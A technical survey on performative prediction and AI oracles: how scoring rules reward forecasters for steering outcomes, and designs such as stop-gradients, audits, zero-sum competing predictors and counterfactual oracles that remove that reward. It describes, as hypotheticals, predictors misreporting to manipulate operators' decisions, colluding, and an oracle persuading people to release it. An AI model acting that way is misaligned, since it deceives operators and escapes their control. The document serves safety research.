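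Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where we draw its boundary. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before, so it fails the test for agency. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a frozen reinforcement learning policy as an agent, but they do count the training process that produced it.

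A predictor that learned from archived questions and now has frozen parameters fails the test. If depositors stopped reading newspapers, its published forecasts would no longer affect runs, but it would give the same answers to the same queries. Including its training in the system does not give it an incentive to influence runs, since retraining on the same archive would produce the same predictor. Training would, however, respond to a change in the scoring rule. So we can draw the answer as a square when we include training, but the only route from it to the score is the direct arrow, as in the first diagram.

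Language models complicate this because a frozen model can still read about a change. If an article in the query reports that depositors now ignore forecasts, the model may give a different probability. An honest forecaster should do the same, since the chance of a run has changed. The formal version of the test also requires that a decision stop adapting once it no longer affects anything, which separates an honest forecaster from a system that answers only to score well. If nobody will read or score the answer, an honest forecaster who learns that the bank is in trouble will still raise its probability of a run, but the other system has no reason to, so only the other system's answer counts as a decision. This would be hard to test, because a trained model may behave as if its answer will be scored even when it won't be.

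Other recent work defines agency in similar ways. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition in *Discovering Agents* under the name "functional agency". Jørgensen and colleagues note that a rock counts as an agent if we allow a utility that is the same whatever happens, so they call a system a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances. They also prove, under some technical conditions, that parts with unchanging rules cannot combine into a non-trivial agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead requires an agent to generate its own policy, and rules out any language model that keeps no memory between interactions. That standard also excludes a frozen predictor without memory, but it probably includes a forecasting bot that remembers its past scores and revises its method, even if its parameters never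 change.

When developers retrain a predictor on the outcomes of its own forecasts, however, the predictor and its training together pass the basic test, because a change in how depositors react would change the outcomes and so the next version. Such a predictor can adapt to its influence without exploiting it. Suppose the newspaper's AI publishes 60 percent and runs follow 60 percent of the time. Supervised retraining would leave the forecast at 60, because it already matches the data. Training that tried 10, 60 and 90 percent in public and reinforced whichever scored best would move the forecast to 10 or 90, which each score 0.82, compared with 0.52 for 60. The path criterion assumes a system that maximizes its score, so it describes this second procedure much better than supervised retraining.

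## How a proper scoring rule rewards changing the outcome

Suppose a website publishes a predictor's forecast of the chance that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. Donors like to back campaigns that look likely to succeed, so a higher forecast brings in more money. A predictor that maximizes its expected score will take this into account. In general, it will change the campaign's chances by publishing a forecast that differs from its own estimate of what those chances will be after publication.

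Here p is the published forecast and f(p) is the probability of success once donors have read it (written q(p) earlier). A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, so that it is still accurate after people react to it. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast has a higher expected score S(p, f(p)), taking into account the forecast's own effect on the outcome. Machine learning researchers, following a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, also use the term "performatively stable", which under a strictly proper rule means the same as being a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because a predictor that publishes one reports what it believes will happen once the forecast is published.

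### A worked example

Let f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p. The campaign has a 36 percent chance if the website publishes 0, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises that chance by 4 points. The only fixed point is 0.60.

For a yes-or-no question, the expected quadratic score splits into two parts:

S(p, f(p)) = G(f(p)) − 2(p − f(p))².

The first part is the expected score of an honest forecast at the resulting probability, and it grows as that probability moves away from one half. The second is a penalty for the gap between the forecast and that probability. Both parts depend on p because the forecast affects donors. If it didn't, the first part would be constant, and the predictor would do best by closing the gap.

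To find the best forecast, write f(p) = a + bp and expand the expression:

S(p, f(p)) = 1 − 2a + (4a − 2b)p − (2 − 4b)p².

If b is less than one half, the graph of this is a hill. Setting its slope to zero puts the top at

p = (2a − b)/(2 − 4b).

With a = 0.36 and b = 0.4, the forecast with the highest expected score is 0.32/0.40 = 0.80. Publishing it raises the campaign's true chance to 0.68 and gives an expected score of 0.536, compared with 0.520 for the accurate forecast of 0.60. The table breaks down this gain and compares it with a case in which donors are less attentive.

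| | f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p | f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best forecast | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| True probability after the best forecast | 0.68 | 0.6125 |
| Gap between forecast and truth | 0.12 | 0.0375 |
| Score gained because the outcome is more predictable | 0.0448 | 0.0053 |
| Score lost to the gap | 0.0288 | 0.0028 |
| Net gain over the fixed point | 0.0160 | 0.0025 |

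The predictor pushes the campaign toward certain success and also misreports its chance of succeeding. It has to misreport because it can only raise the true probability above 0.60 by publishing a number that is higher still.

Near the fixed point, the penalty for misreporting is very small because it grows with the square of the gap between the forecast and the true chance. For example, publishing 0.61 makes the true chance 0.604. The gap of 0.006 lowers the expected score by only 0.00007, while the more predictable outcome raises it by 0.0016. A small misreport therefore improves the expected score whenever it makes the outcome more predictable.

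The direction depends on where the campaign stands. If f(p) = 0.24 + 0.4p, the fixed point is 0.40 and the best forecast is 0.20, which lowers the true chance to 0.32. A website using this predictor would make its weaker campaigns more likely to fail. Stronger influence makes the distortion worse. If f(p) = 0.24 + 0.6p, the fixed point is again 0.60, but the graph no longer has a peak, and the best forecast is 1.00, which raises the true chance to 0.84.

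### The bank run again

In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the probability of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at the three accurate forecasts, 10, 60 and 90 percent. Among these, the expected quadratic score depends only on how predictable the outcome is, so 10 and 90 percent tie at 0.82, while 60 percent has an expected score of 0.52.

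The tie disappears if the predictor can also publish inaccurate forecasts. If the newspaper's AI announces that a run is certain, the true probability becomes 94.6 percent and the expected score is 0.892. If it announces that a run is impossible, the true probability becomes 8.1 percent and the expected score is 0.838. The AI would score highest by announcing that a run is certain, but only because depositors in this example follow an extreme warning slightly more closely than an extreme reassurance.

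Designers could break the tie by subtracting a point whenever a run occurs, which leaves the rule strictly proper. The three accurate forecasts would then earn 0.72, −0.08 and −0.08. This would favour the safe forecast, but only because the designers had given the predictor a goal about banks, and they would need to know in advance which outcome to discourage. They could never make 60 percent the highest-scoring of the three. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, because G is convex, a fixed point between two others never has the highest score.

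### Results for all proper rules

Oesterheld and colleagues show that no strictly proper scoring rule is immune to this problem. For any such rule, and any probability p* other than 0 or 1, the world can respond to forecasts in a way that makes p* the only accurate forecast but gives some other forecast a higher expected score.

The proof starts from a world in which every forecast comes true, so f(p) = p. Since G is strictly convex, some forecast p′ has a higher expected score than p*. The proof then weakens the response slightly, so that for any forecast other than p*, the true probability is a little closer to p* than the forecast is. Only p* is now accurate. But the expected score of p′ changes smoothly as the response weakens, so if the change is small enough, p′ still scores higher than p*.

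Such cases are also typical. When an optimal forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of S(p, f(p)) must be zero there, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

Here f′(p) measures how much the true probability responds to a small change in the forecast, G′ is the slope of G, and G″ is the rate at which that slope changes. At a fixed point the left side is zero, so the right side must be too. Either people must not respond to small changes in the forecast, or the fixed point must be at the minimum of G, which is 0.5 for the quadratic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that either condition holds at a fixed point is zero.

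The same equation limits the gap between the forecast and the true chance. Let L be the most points the true chance can move for each point of change in the forecast. For the quadratic rule, G′/G″ is p − 0.5, so the gap is at most L/2. For the log rule, G′/G″ never exceeds about 0.22 in size, so the gap is at most about 0.22L. In the crowdfunding example with b = 0.4, the best forecast under the log rule is about 0.73, which makes the true chance 0.65, while the best forecast under the quadratic rule is 0.80. If L is less than 1, the forecast's distance from the fixed point is at most the limit on the gap divided by 1 − L. An optimal forecast is therefore close to an accurate one when people barely react to forecasts, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* reports similar approximations for machine learning models in general.

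For yes-or-no questions, designers can make the limit on the gap as small as they like. If G is an exponential curve with slope e^(Kp), the ratio G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere, and a large K keeps the gap below L/K. But the penalties for misreporting then become very uneven. Keeping the gap within one percentage point when L is 0.4 takes K = 40, and then a small misreport lowers the expected score nearly 800 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained on this rule would learn little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the guarantee tightens. The exponential rule also still rewards changing the outcome. G rises all the way from 0 to 1, so in the bank example a forecast near 90 percent would earn a higher expected score than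 one near 10 percent.

This partial solution fails with three or more outcomes. For a given L, no strictly proper rule can reduce misreporting below a certain amount, which is at least proportional to L when L is small. The proof uses the contours of G, the lines along which an honest forecast earns the same score. Some contour always has a nearly straight stretch, where moving the forecast along the contour lowers its expected score only slightly. If the world responds by moving the true probabilities toward contours with higher scores, the dishonest forecast scores better than the honest one. Most questions an operator would ask a powerful predictor have many possible answers, so this negative result matters more than the positive result for two outcomes.

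### How large the errors are

Oesterheld and colleagues also computed optimal forecasts numerically. With two outcomes and a true chance that changes linearly with the forecast, the largest gaps between the two reached the theoretical limits for every slope up to 0.5. For example, suppose each percentage point of forecast moves a campaign's chance of success by a quarter of a point, and a forecast of 83 percent would be accurate. The quadratic rule then gives the best expected score to a forecast of 100 percent, which raises the true chance to only 87.5 percent. At slopes above 0.5, the largest gap shrinks because the true chance follows the forecast more closely. The forecasts become more accurate, but the predictor also changes the outcome more.

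For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random responses and dropped the 52 that took more than two minutes to compute. They measured the gap between forecast and truth as a distance, the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities. In the remaining 948 cases, the gap averaged 0.100, and the distance from forecast to fixed point averaged 0.152. The median gap was 0.076, so a minority of large errors raised the average. The fixed point's distance from even odds predicted the size of the gap somewhat better than the strength of the influence did.

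In the five-outcome simulations, the true probabilities were a mixture of five random distributions, and the forecast alone set the weights. Few real forecasts influence events that much. The simulations show that substantial misreporting doesn't require a contrived response to the forecast, but we can't use them to estimate how large the misreporting would be for an actual bank or election.

### Training that ends at a fixed point

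All of this assumes a predictor that maximizes S(p, f(p)). Some training methods instead hold the outcome constant while adjusting the forecast, and these tend to end at fixed points.

The simplest method is repeated retraining. Developers publish a forecast, record what happens, fit the next forecast to the results, and repeat. If the crowdfunding website first publishes a forecast of 80 percent, 68 percent of similar campaigns succeed, so the next forecast is 68. The following forecasts are 63.2 and 61.3, and they approach 60, with the distance from 60 falling to 0.4 times its previous value each round. No step rewards the predictor for having raised the campaigns' chances.

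Gradient training can do the same thing more gradually. At any forecast p, the slope of the expected quadratic score is the sum of two terms:

4(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(4p − 2).

The first term comes from moving the forecast toward the true probability, and the second from the true probability changing in response to the forecast. At 0.60 in the first crowdfunding example, the first term is zero but the second is 0.16, so a predictor following the full slope would leave the fixed point and climb to 0.80. Standard machine learning software offers a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when calculating the slope. Applying it to f(p) removes the second term, and training then settles at 0.60.

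Ordinary gradient training on recorded outcomes already leaves out the term for how the forecast changes the outcome, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the term is easily reintroduced. A reinforcement learning method that estimates how the average score depends on the forecast restores it, as does searching for the learning algorithm that accumulates the highest score.

They explain the difference between the two kinds of training with a game between two players. The forecaster chooses the forecast p to match the world, and the other player chooses the world's probabilities to match f(p). If the players move at the same time, the only stable outcomes (Nash equilibria, in which neither player gains by changing its move alone) are fixed points. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the other player's reply, it picks the performative optimum.

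No-regret learning reaches fixed points because it compares forecasts differently. A learner's regret is how much more it could have scored with better forecasts of the outcomes that actually occurred, ignoring that other forecasts would have produced other outcomes. When a forecaster always publishes 80 percent, 68 percent of the campaigns succeed, and a forecast of 68 percent would have scored 0.0288 more per campaign on those outcomes. A forecaster that always publishes 60 percent has no regret, although it scores 0.016 less per campaign than the one that publishes 80 percent. Under some continuity conditions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a learner's average regret goes to zero if and only if its average forecasting error does.

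In a prediction market, people see a blend of many traders' forecasts, so each trader has little influence over the outcome. If the blend is a weighted average and traders are scored by the quadratic rule, a trader with 1 percent of the weight can gain only from misreports that are at most a hundredth of the usual size. The market's forecast is close to a fixed point when every trader has a small weight, but a trader with a large weight can still distort it. The result also assumes that traders act separately, so a developer who filled the market with coordinated copies of one predictor would lose this protection against distortion.

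These methods don't always converge. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies models with many parameters. Retraining converges when the model's influence is weak relative to the curvature of its loss. The paper proves that just past that threshold, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which researchers doubt any efficient method can do. This is true even with a quadratic loss and a straight-line response like those above. A single yes-or-no question with a continuous response is much easier, because repeatedly halving the interval locates a fixed point.

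Sometimes no fixed point exists. Suppose a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is 50 percent or less, and pupils graduate if and only if they get help. If the model forecasts 0, the pupil gets help and graduates. The retrained model then forecasts 1, so the help stops and the pupil drops out. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by letting the developer choose at random among several models. They prove that if a no-regret algorithm runs for long enough, a random choice among all the models it produced is approximately stable, however people respond to forecasts. A mixture of models is stable if no single alternative model would have done better on the data that the mixture generated.

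### Audits and other ways to grade honesty

Another approach is to keep a predictor that maximizes its reward but change how that reward is calculated. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit. The forecaster receives an ordinary score, minus a fixed penalty if it is caught misreporting. The probability of being caught rises with the distance between the forecast and the event's true probability.

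Chan's formula for the quadratic rule applies to the first crowdfunding example if the score is minus the squared error and the chance of being caught is the squared distance. Without an audit, the best forecast is 0.80. A penalty of 1 for being caught lowers it to 0.633, and a penalty of 10 lowers it to 0.604. It never quite reaches 0.60, because a tiny misreport's expected penalty and loss of accuracy are both negligible compared with the gain from influencing the outcome. Chan proves that this holds for every strictly proper rule and any penalty, except when the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

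The fix is to drop the scoring rule. If the forecaster receives the same payment whatever happens and still faces the audit, it can do better only by not getting caught, so honesty is optimal. Chan compares the payment to a salary, a familiar arrangement for a person, but finds it unclear how to impose the penalty on an algorithm. A developer could subtract the penalty from the reward during training, but someone would first have to work out the true probability, and an operator who could do that would have little need for the predictor.

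Chan's audit also uses a questionable standard of honesty, because it compares the forecast with the event's probability before any forecast is published. In one of Chan's models, a near-certain election forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home and makes the race closer. If a candidate has a 90 percent chance beforehand, publishing 90 percent cuts that chance to about 64 percent, and the only forecast that matches the resulting chance is about 78 percent. The audit would penalize the forecaster for publishing 78 percent but not for publishing 90 percent.

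*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes a better audit, which compares the forecast p with what happened after publication. In the quadratic score, the term G(f(p)) rewards predictable outcomes and the term 2(p − f(p))² penalizes misreporting, where f(p) is the probability of the outcome once p is published. The paper proposes scoring the forecaster only on misreporting, so the forecaster gains nothing from making the world more predictable. If an accurate forecast exists, only accurate forecasts get the best score.

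The operator doesn't know f(p) and must estimate it from several events that followed the same forecast. Suppose the website publishes 80 percent for 100 similar campaigns and 68 succeed. The squared gap is 0.12² = 0.0144. Chance variation in the number of successes inflates the squared gap on average, so the operator subtracts 0.68 × 0.32/99, or about 0.0022, and grades the forecaster on the remaining 0.0122. This estimate is right on average with two or more events, but it can't be computed from one. That rules it out for many of the questions where influence is most worrying, such as whether a particular bank will fail this month. Boeken and colleagues also study forecasts conditional on an action, which avoid some of these problems and raise others.

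### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Training or grading a predictor so that it reports fixed points removes the reward for misreporting and for steering toward certainty, but it doesn't ensure that the fixed point leads to a good outcome. Under the grade that Boeken and colleagues propose, all three accurate forecasts of the bank run get the same score, including the one that brings on a run nine times in ten.

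When a predictor is repeatedly retrained, its starting forecast determines where it settles. If the newspaper's AI first publishes 50 percent, fewer runs follow than it predicted, and successive versions drift down to 10 percent. If it first publishes 70 percent, more runs follow than it predicted, and they drift up to 90. A forecast of exactly 60 would stay there, but any small error would grow until the forecast reached 10 or 90. Nobody is trying to cause a run, and the records would show the model becoming more accurate throughout. *When Predictions Shape Reality* warns of a similar danger in deployed models, which can settle at stable points that are unfair to some of the people they classify. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a predictor is probably still safer than one that seeks the best score, because the outcome depends on accidents of its starting point rather than on an objective.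 An operator could also try to ask only questions with a single, harmless fixed point, or to choose among fixed points at deployment.

An accurate forecast can also be nearly useless. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems in 1954 to show that accurate public forecasts can exist even when people react to them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a learner can find such forecasts efficiently, but also gives an example of bad ones. In the example, an event's probability always ends up one percentage point closer to 50 percent than the forecast was. A predictor that randomly alternates between 50 percent and slightly above 50 percent would pass every reasonable test of accuracy, yet its average squared error would be about 0.25, the worst available. Publishing 0 or 100 percent would cut the error to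 0.01, because the event would almost always turn out as predicted.

The paper concludes that a good predictor should actively steer events, while Oesterheld and colleagues regard this behaviour as the danger. The two positions are closer than they look, because the paper also allows for a loss that includes how desirable the outcome is, and steering under such a loss could serve people well. A pure accuracy score has no such term, so it would reward steering a campaign to certain failure as highly as steering it to certain success.

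## Forecasts that guide a decision

Many forecasts change events by changing somebody's decision. Hudson imagines a hospital that gives intensive-care patients extra attention if a model puts their chance of death above 70 percent. One type of patient dies 90 percent of the time without the extra care and 20 percent with it. No forecast for these patients is accurate, because a forecast of 90 percent gets them the care and a forecast of 20 percent leaves them without it. The performatively optimal forecast is exactly 70 percent, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care, and 90 percent of the patients then die.

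A partial remedy is to ask for two conditional forecasts, one assuming that the hospital gives extra care and one assuming that it doesn't. The answers, 20 and 90 percent, are accurate whatever the hospital decides after reading them. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if all we know is the causal diagram, an accurate conditional forecast is certain to exist only when the diagram leaves no connection between forecast and outcome once we know the action. This condition isn't met when a regulator asks for forecasts of a bank run with and without a deposit guarantee and depositors also read the answers.

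### The forecast that nobody checks

Conditional forecasts give the predictor a new way to influence events. The hospital will either give the care or withhold it, so it can score only one of the two forecasts. In 2010 the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed why this matters with an example. Action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. The operator wants success, so it takes whichever action has the higher forecast. It then scores the forecast for that action with the log rule.

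| | Honest predictor | Predictor that understates action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for action 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Forecast for action 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Action taken | 1 | 2 |
| True chance of success | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Expected log score | 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693 | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562 |
| Expected quadratic score | 0.500 | 0.625 |

If the predictor understates action 1's chance of success, the operator chooses action 2 instead. This halves the operator's chance of success but gains the predictor 0.131 points, because failure under action 2 is easier to predict than the 50-50 outcome of action 1.

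In the crowdfunding example, the predictor lost part of its gain because the operator scored its false forecast. Here the false forecast doesn't lower the predictor's score, because nobody finds out how action 1 would have gone. The forecast for action 2 is accurate, so the predictor would look well calibrated in the operator's records. The hospital has the same problem. Under the quadratic rule, the model's expected score is 0.68 if it forecasts honestly. If it forecasts that extra care would raise the death rate above 90 percent, the hospital withholds the care and the model's expected score is 0.82.

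The loss to the operator can be much larger. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare a best action that leads to one of several equally likely outcomes with a bad action that always leads to the same bad outcome. With ten outcomes, a predictor scored by the quadratic rule has an expected score of 0.1 if the operator takes the best action and 1 if the operator takes the bad one.

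### The impossibility theorem

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a single predictor and an operator who always takes the action with the forecast it likes best. A rule is symmetric if swapping the labels "success" and "failure" in both the forecast and the result leaves the score unchanged. In this setting, no such rule can make honesty optimal in every case while strictly rewarding accuracy about the action taken.

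In the example, when a rule scores only the forecast for the action taken, symmetry makes G, the expected score of an honest forecast, the same at 0.25 and 0.75. G is strictly convex, so it must be lower at 0.5, halfway between them. The predictor therefore always expects a higher score from action 2 than from action 1.

An asymmetric rule can avoid the problem. Suppose the operator adds 2 points to the quadratic score whenever the action succeeds. The expected score of an honest forecast is then 1 + 2q², where q is the chance of success, so the predictor does best when the operator takes the action most likely to succeed. But this rule requires the operator to specify that success is good. With many possible outcomes, the operator would have to put a value on each, and Hudson notes that specifying human values in full is a famously difficult part of AI alignment.

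Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result for operators who don't always take the action that looks best. Some ways of responding to forecasts lead to the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are accurate. The predictor may then score best by giving an inaccurate forecast, even for the action the operator takes. No ordinary scoring rule removes this incentive for all such ways of responding, except one that gives every forecast the same score.

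### Taking every action some of the time

The operator can make every forecast affect the predictor's expected score by choosing the action at random. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues give every action some chance of selection and divide the predictor's score by the probability of the action taken. An action with probability d then contributes d × (score/d) to the expected total, so d cancels. In the example, an honest predictor expects −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, whichever action the operator favours. Reporting 0.2 for action 1 lowers the first term to −0.916, so the misreport now reduces the expected total by 0.223.

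They designed this for decision markets, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson. A decision market has one prediction market for each possible action, and the organizer cancels bets on the actions not taken. Chen and colleagues imagine a manager choosing between two developers. The markets give developer A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and developer B 80 percent, while one trader believes the true figures are 70 and 80. If the manager hires B, the trader earns nothing for knowing more about A. So the trader raises A's figure to 70 and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A, and the trader profits from the correction to A's figure. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), using such markets for real decisions still appears hard.

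Chen and colleagues prove that strict incentives for honesty about every action require the operator to give every action a positive probability, so the operator must sometimes take an action it believes is bad. It can make this rare, but if an action has one chance in a thousand, the operator must multiply the score by a thousand when it takes that action. As the probability shrinks, the possible score grows without limit. Chen and colleagues admit that a commitment to follow the random draw isn't credible, since a manager who wants the faster developer won't hire the slower one just because the draw selected them. Hudson adds that in machine learning, very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. If an action might kill thousands of people, an operator shouldn't accept the random draw at all.

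*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on an observable proxy for each action's consequences. Their scores no longer depend on the decision, so the operator can simply take the best action. This requires a good proxy for the results of actions nobody has taken.

### Paying the predictor for good results

Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the operator's choice deterministic but reward the expert in proportion to the operator's utility, a measure of how good the outcome is. The expert then has an incentive to help the operator choose the best action. The operator can also learn how good that action is by selling the expert shares in the project at a rising price.

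Under the quadratic rule with a 2-point bonus for success, a predictor that reports p receives 1 − 2p² points, plus 4p if the action succeeds. In effect, it buys 4p shares for 2p² points, and each share is worth one point if the action succeeds. The price of the next share starts at zero and reaches p after 4p shares. A predictor that believes the chance of success is 0.5 therefore buys two shares and stops, because any further share would cost more than the 0.5 points it expects to get back.

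This method reveals less than a full forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that an operator who wants the expert to recommend the best action can strictly reward honesty about that action's expected utility, but not about the rest of its outcome distribution. If an action could lead to a great success or a disaster, the operator can learn its average value but can't reliably reward the expert for revealing the chance of disaster. Any reward for getting such details right would encourage the expert to recommend actions whose details are easy to predict.

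Boeken and colleagues offer a partial solution. If the operator knows that any two actions differ in expected utility by more than some minimum, it can add an accuracy score too small to outweigh that difference. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, a minimum difference of 0.1 allows an accuracy score worth up to 0.1. The method doesn't work when two actions have nearly equal expected utility.

Rewarding the predictor for results also gives it a goal in the world, which designers wanted to avoid by building a predictor. The operator has to specify its utility or report it afterwards, and Hudson warns that the scheme can fail when outcomes change the operator's preferences or its ability to report them. A predictor rewarded for reported satisfaction might recommend whatever makes the operator report being satisfied.

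### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's own solution avoids both random choices and a utility function by using at least two predictors. The operator scores each one on how much better it did than the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − [sum of s(pⱼ, q) over the other predictors j]/(n − 1).

Here pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the action taken, q is the true distribution of outcomes under that action, n is the number of predictors, and s is the expected score under a symmetric, strictly proper rule. With two predictors, each gets its own score minus the other's, so the two differences always add up to zero.

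If both predictors in the example are honest, each expects a score of −0.693 − (−0.693) = 0 under action 1 and −0.562 − (−0.562) = 0 under action 2. A more predictable outcome raises both ordinary scores equally, so neither predictor gains from steering the operator's choice. For any given action, a predictor can't change its rival's score, so it still does best by forecasting honestly.

When the predictors disagree about an action, the operator in Hudson's main version believes the more favourable forecast. If one predictor reports 0.2 for action 1 and the other reports 0.5, the operator takes action 1 and the first predictor loses 0.223 points to the second. If both report 0.2 for action 1, the operator takes action 2 and both score zero, but either could gain 0.223 points by reporting 0.5 instead. Overstating an action also fails, because if both predictors reported 0.6 for action 2, either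 could gain about 0.25 points by switching to the true 0.25, without changing the operator's choice.

Hudson proves that when all the predictors know the true probabilities, the operator takes its preferred action in every Nash equilibrium and the forecasts for that action are accurate. With two predictors, the operator can average the forecasts instead if it maximizes expected utility. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this, so developers are unlikely to get these incentives by accident.

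Forecasts for actions not taken can still be wrong, but the error is limited. In the example, both predictors could report a chance as low as about 8 percent for action 2, when the true chance is 25 percent. If both reported less than that, one of them could switch to just over 50 percent, get the operator to take action 2, and still outscore the other. An operator that wants accurate forecasts for several actions can randomize among only the ones it finds acceptable, so it never has to risk a catastrophic action.

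If the operator describes actions vaguely, the forecast can still influence the outcome. For example, a diner who asks only which restaurant to choose may order a different dish because of the forecast. More detailed descriptions reduce this influence but make the list of actions longer. The operator can split the list in half, ask what will happen if it chooses from each half, and repeat with the better half. Choosing among a thousand actions this way takes about ten comparisons, and Hudson proves that the process preserves the incentives for honesty.

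### Experiments in a toy environment

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated operator with random preferences favoured actions with higher expected utility but sometimes took others. Training used the log score and let the gradient flow through the operator's choice, so it directly rewarded influencing that choice.

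The first experiment compared ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against a fixed copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, it competed against a second forecast from the same model, made slightly different by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The ordinarily trained model became the most accurate about the actions the operator took, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the operator's utility stopped improving. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy and utility kept rising, and the differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

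The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the operator. Competing against an identical copy corrected it about as well as removing the gradient through the operator's choice. This makes sense because identical forecasts have a score difference of zero for every action, so shifting the choice doesn't change that difference. The dropout version corrected the model faster and left the operator better off, though its advantage was significant only over removing the gradient, not over the identical-copy version. Replacing the log score with the quadratic score, averaging the forecasts or using more than two predictors made no major difference.

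These experiments show that zero-sum training can remove an incentive that the experimenter built in. A developer who controls the gradient could get much of the same benefit by blocking it. The toy models did not search for the best-scoring forecast. The zero-sum score matters more for a predictor that does, because blocking a gradient doesn't change which forecast scores best.

### Collusion, unequal knowledge and other actions

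Two predictors can't both raise their scores by colluding, because their scores always sum to zero. If they agree to understate action 1, each gets the same score as if both had been honest, and either can gain by breaking the agreement. Larger groups are harder to manage when the operator averages forecasts, since one honest predictor may not be able to get an action chosen if all the others understate it. Hudson shows that the result still holds if groups can coordinate, because all but one of the predictors could then gain together by exposing the remaining one.

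Collusion is more worrying if the predictors want something besides a high score. Two predictors with a shared goal could give matching false forecasts without lowering their scores. Most work on decision markets assumes that experts don't care which decision the operator makes, but *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who do. Predictors might care if the decision were whether to keep them running. Identical copies may also lack an incentive to be honest. If each expects the other to give the same forecast as it does, each expects a score of zero whatever it reports. Hudson's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that each predictor treats the other's forecast as fixed.

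When one predictor knows more than the other, the original incentive to misreport can return in full. Suppose one predictor knows nothing and always reports 0.5, and the operator averages the two forecasts. If the informed predictor is honest, the averages are 0.5 for action 1 and 0.375 for action 2, so the operator takes action 1 and the informed predictor's margin is zero. If it instead reports 0.2 for action 1, that average falls to 0.35 and the operator takes action 2. The informed predictor then wins by 0.131 points, the same amount a single predictor gained by misreporting. Like the trader who knew more about developer A, it gains by steering the decision toward the action where it has the advantage.

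Hudson regards this as an open problem, but a less serious one when both forecasts come from the same model. He also points out that the differing forecasts in the dropout experiments didn't lead to dishonesty. This is only limited reassurance, because dropout produces random differences, so neither forecaster could count on knowing more than the other about a particular action, as a specialist could.

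A predictor that can also act could give itself an advantage over its rivals. If it secretly made sure that action 1 succeeded and then forecast success with near certainty, it would score almost 0.693 points more than an honest rival that forecast 0.5. Competition removes the reward for making the world easier for everyone to predict, but a predictor can still gain by making the world match its own forecast better than its rivals' forecasts. Hudson's proposal is for pure predictors, so the operator would have to prevent them from doing anything other than forecasting.

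## Scoring only the answers nobody reads

An operator can also remove the reward for influencing events by scoring a forecast only when nobody has read it. A hidden forecast can't frighten depositors or attract donors, so a predictor can raise its score only by being accurate. But an operator who hid every forecast would get no use from the predictor. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed hiding a small random share of the answers and scoring only those. They called the design a counterfactual oracle, and every query to it follows the same steps:

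1. The operator asks about a quantity F that a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure means hiding the answer from people, since a machine keeps a copy. The chance of erasure is small, say 1 percent.
4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the true value of F, compares it with the answer, gives the oracle a score and ends the episode.
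5. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down immediately. Only then do people read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release it from confinement, after which it could give itself the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle that maximizes its reward would give that answer, but a counterfactual oracle gains nothing from it. If people read the answer, the episode has already ended with a reward of zero, and if nobody reads it, the answer can't persuade anyone.

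### Why the best answer ignores its own effect

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule. Since F can be any number, "proper" here means that the best expected score comes from reporting the expected value of F. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is one such rule.

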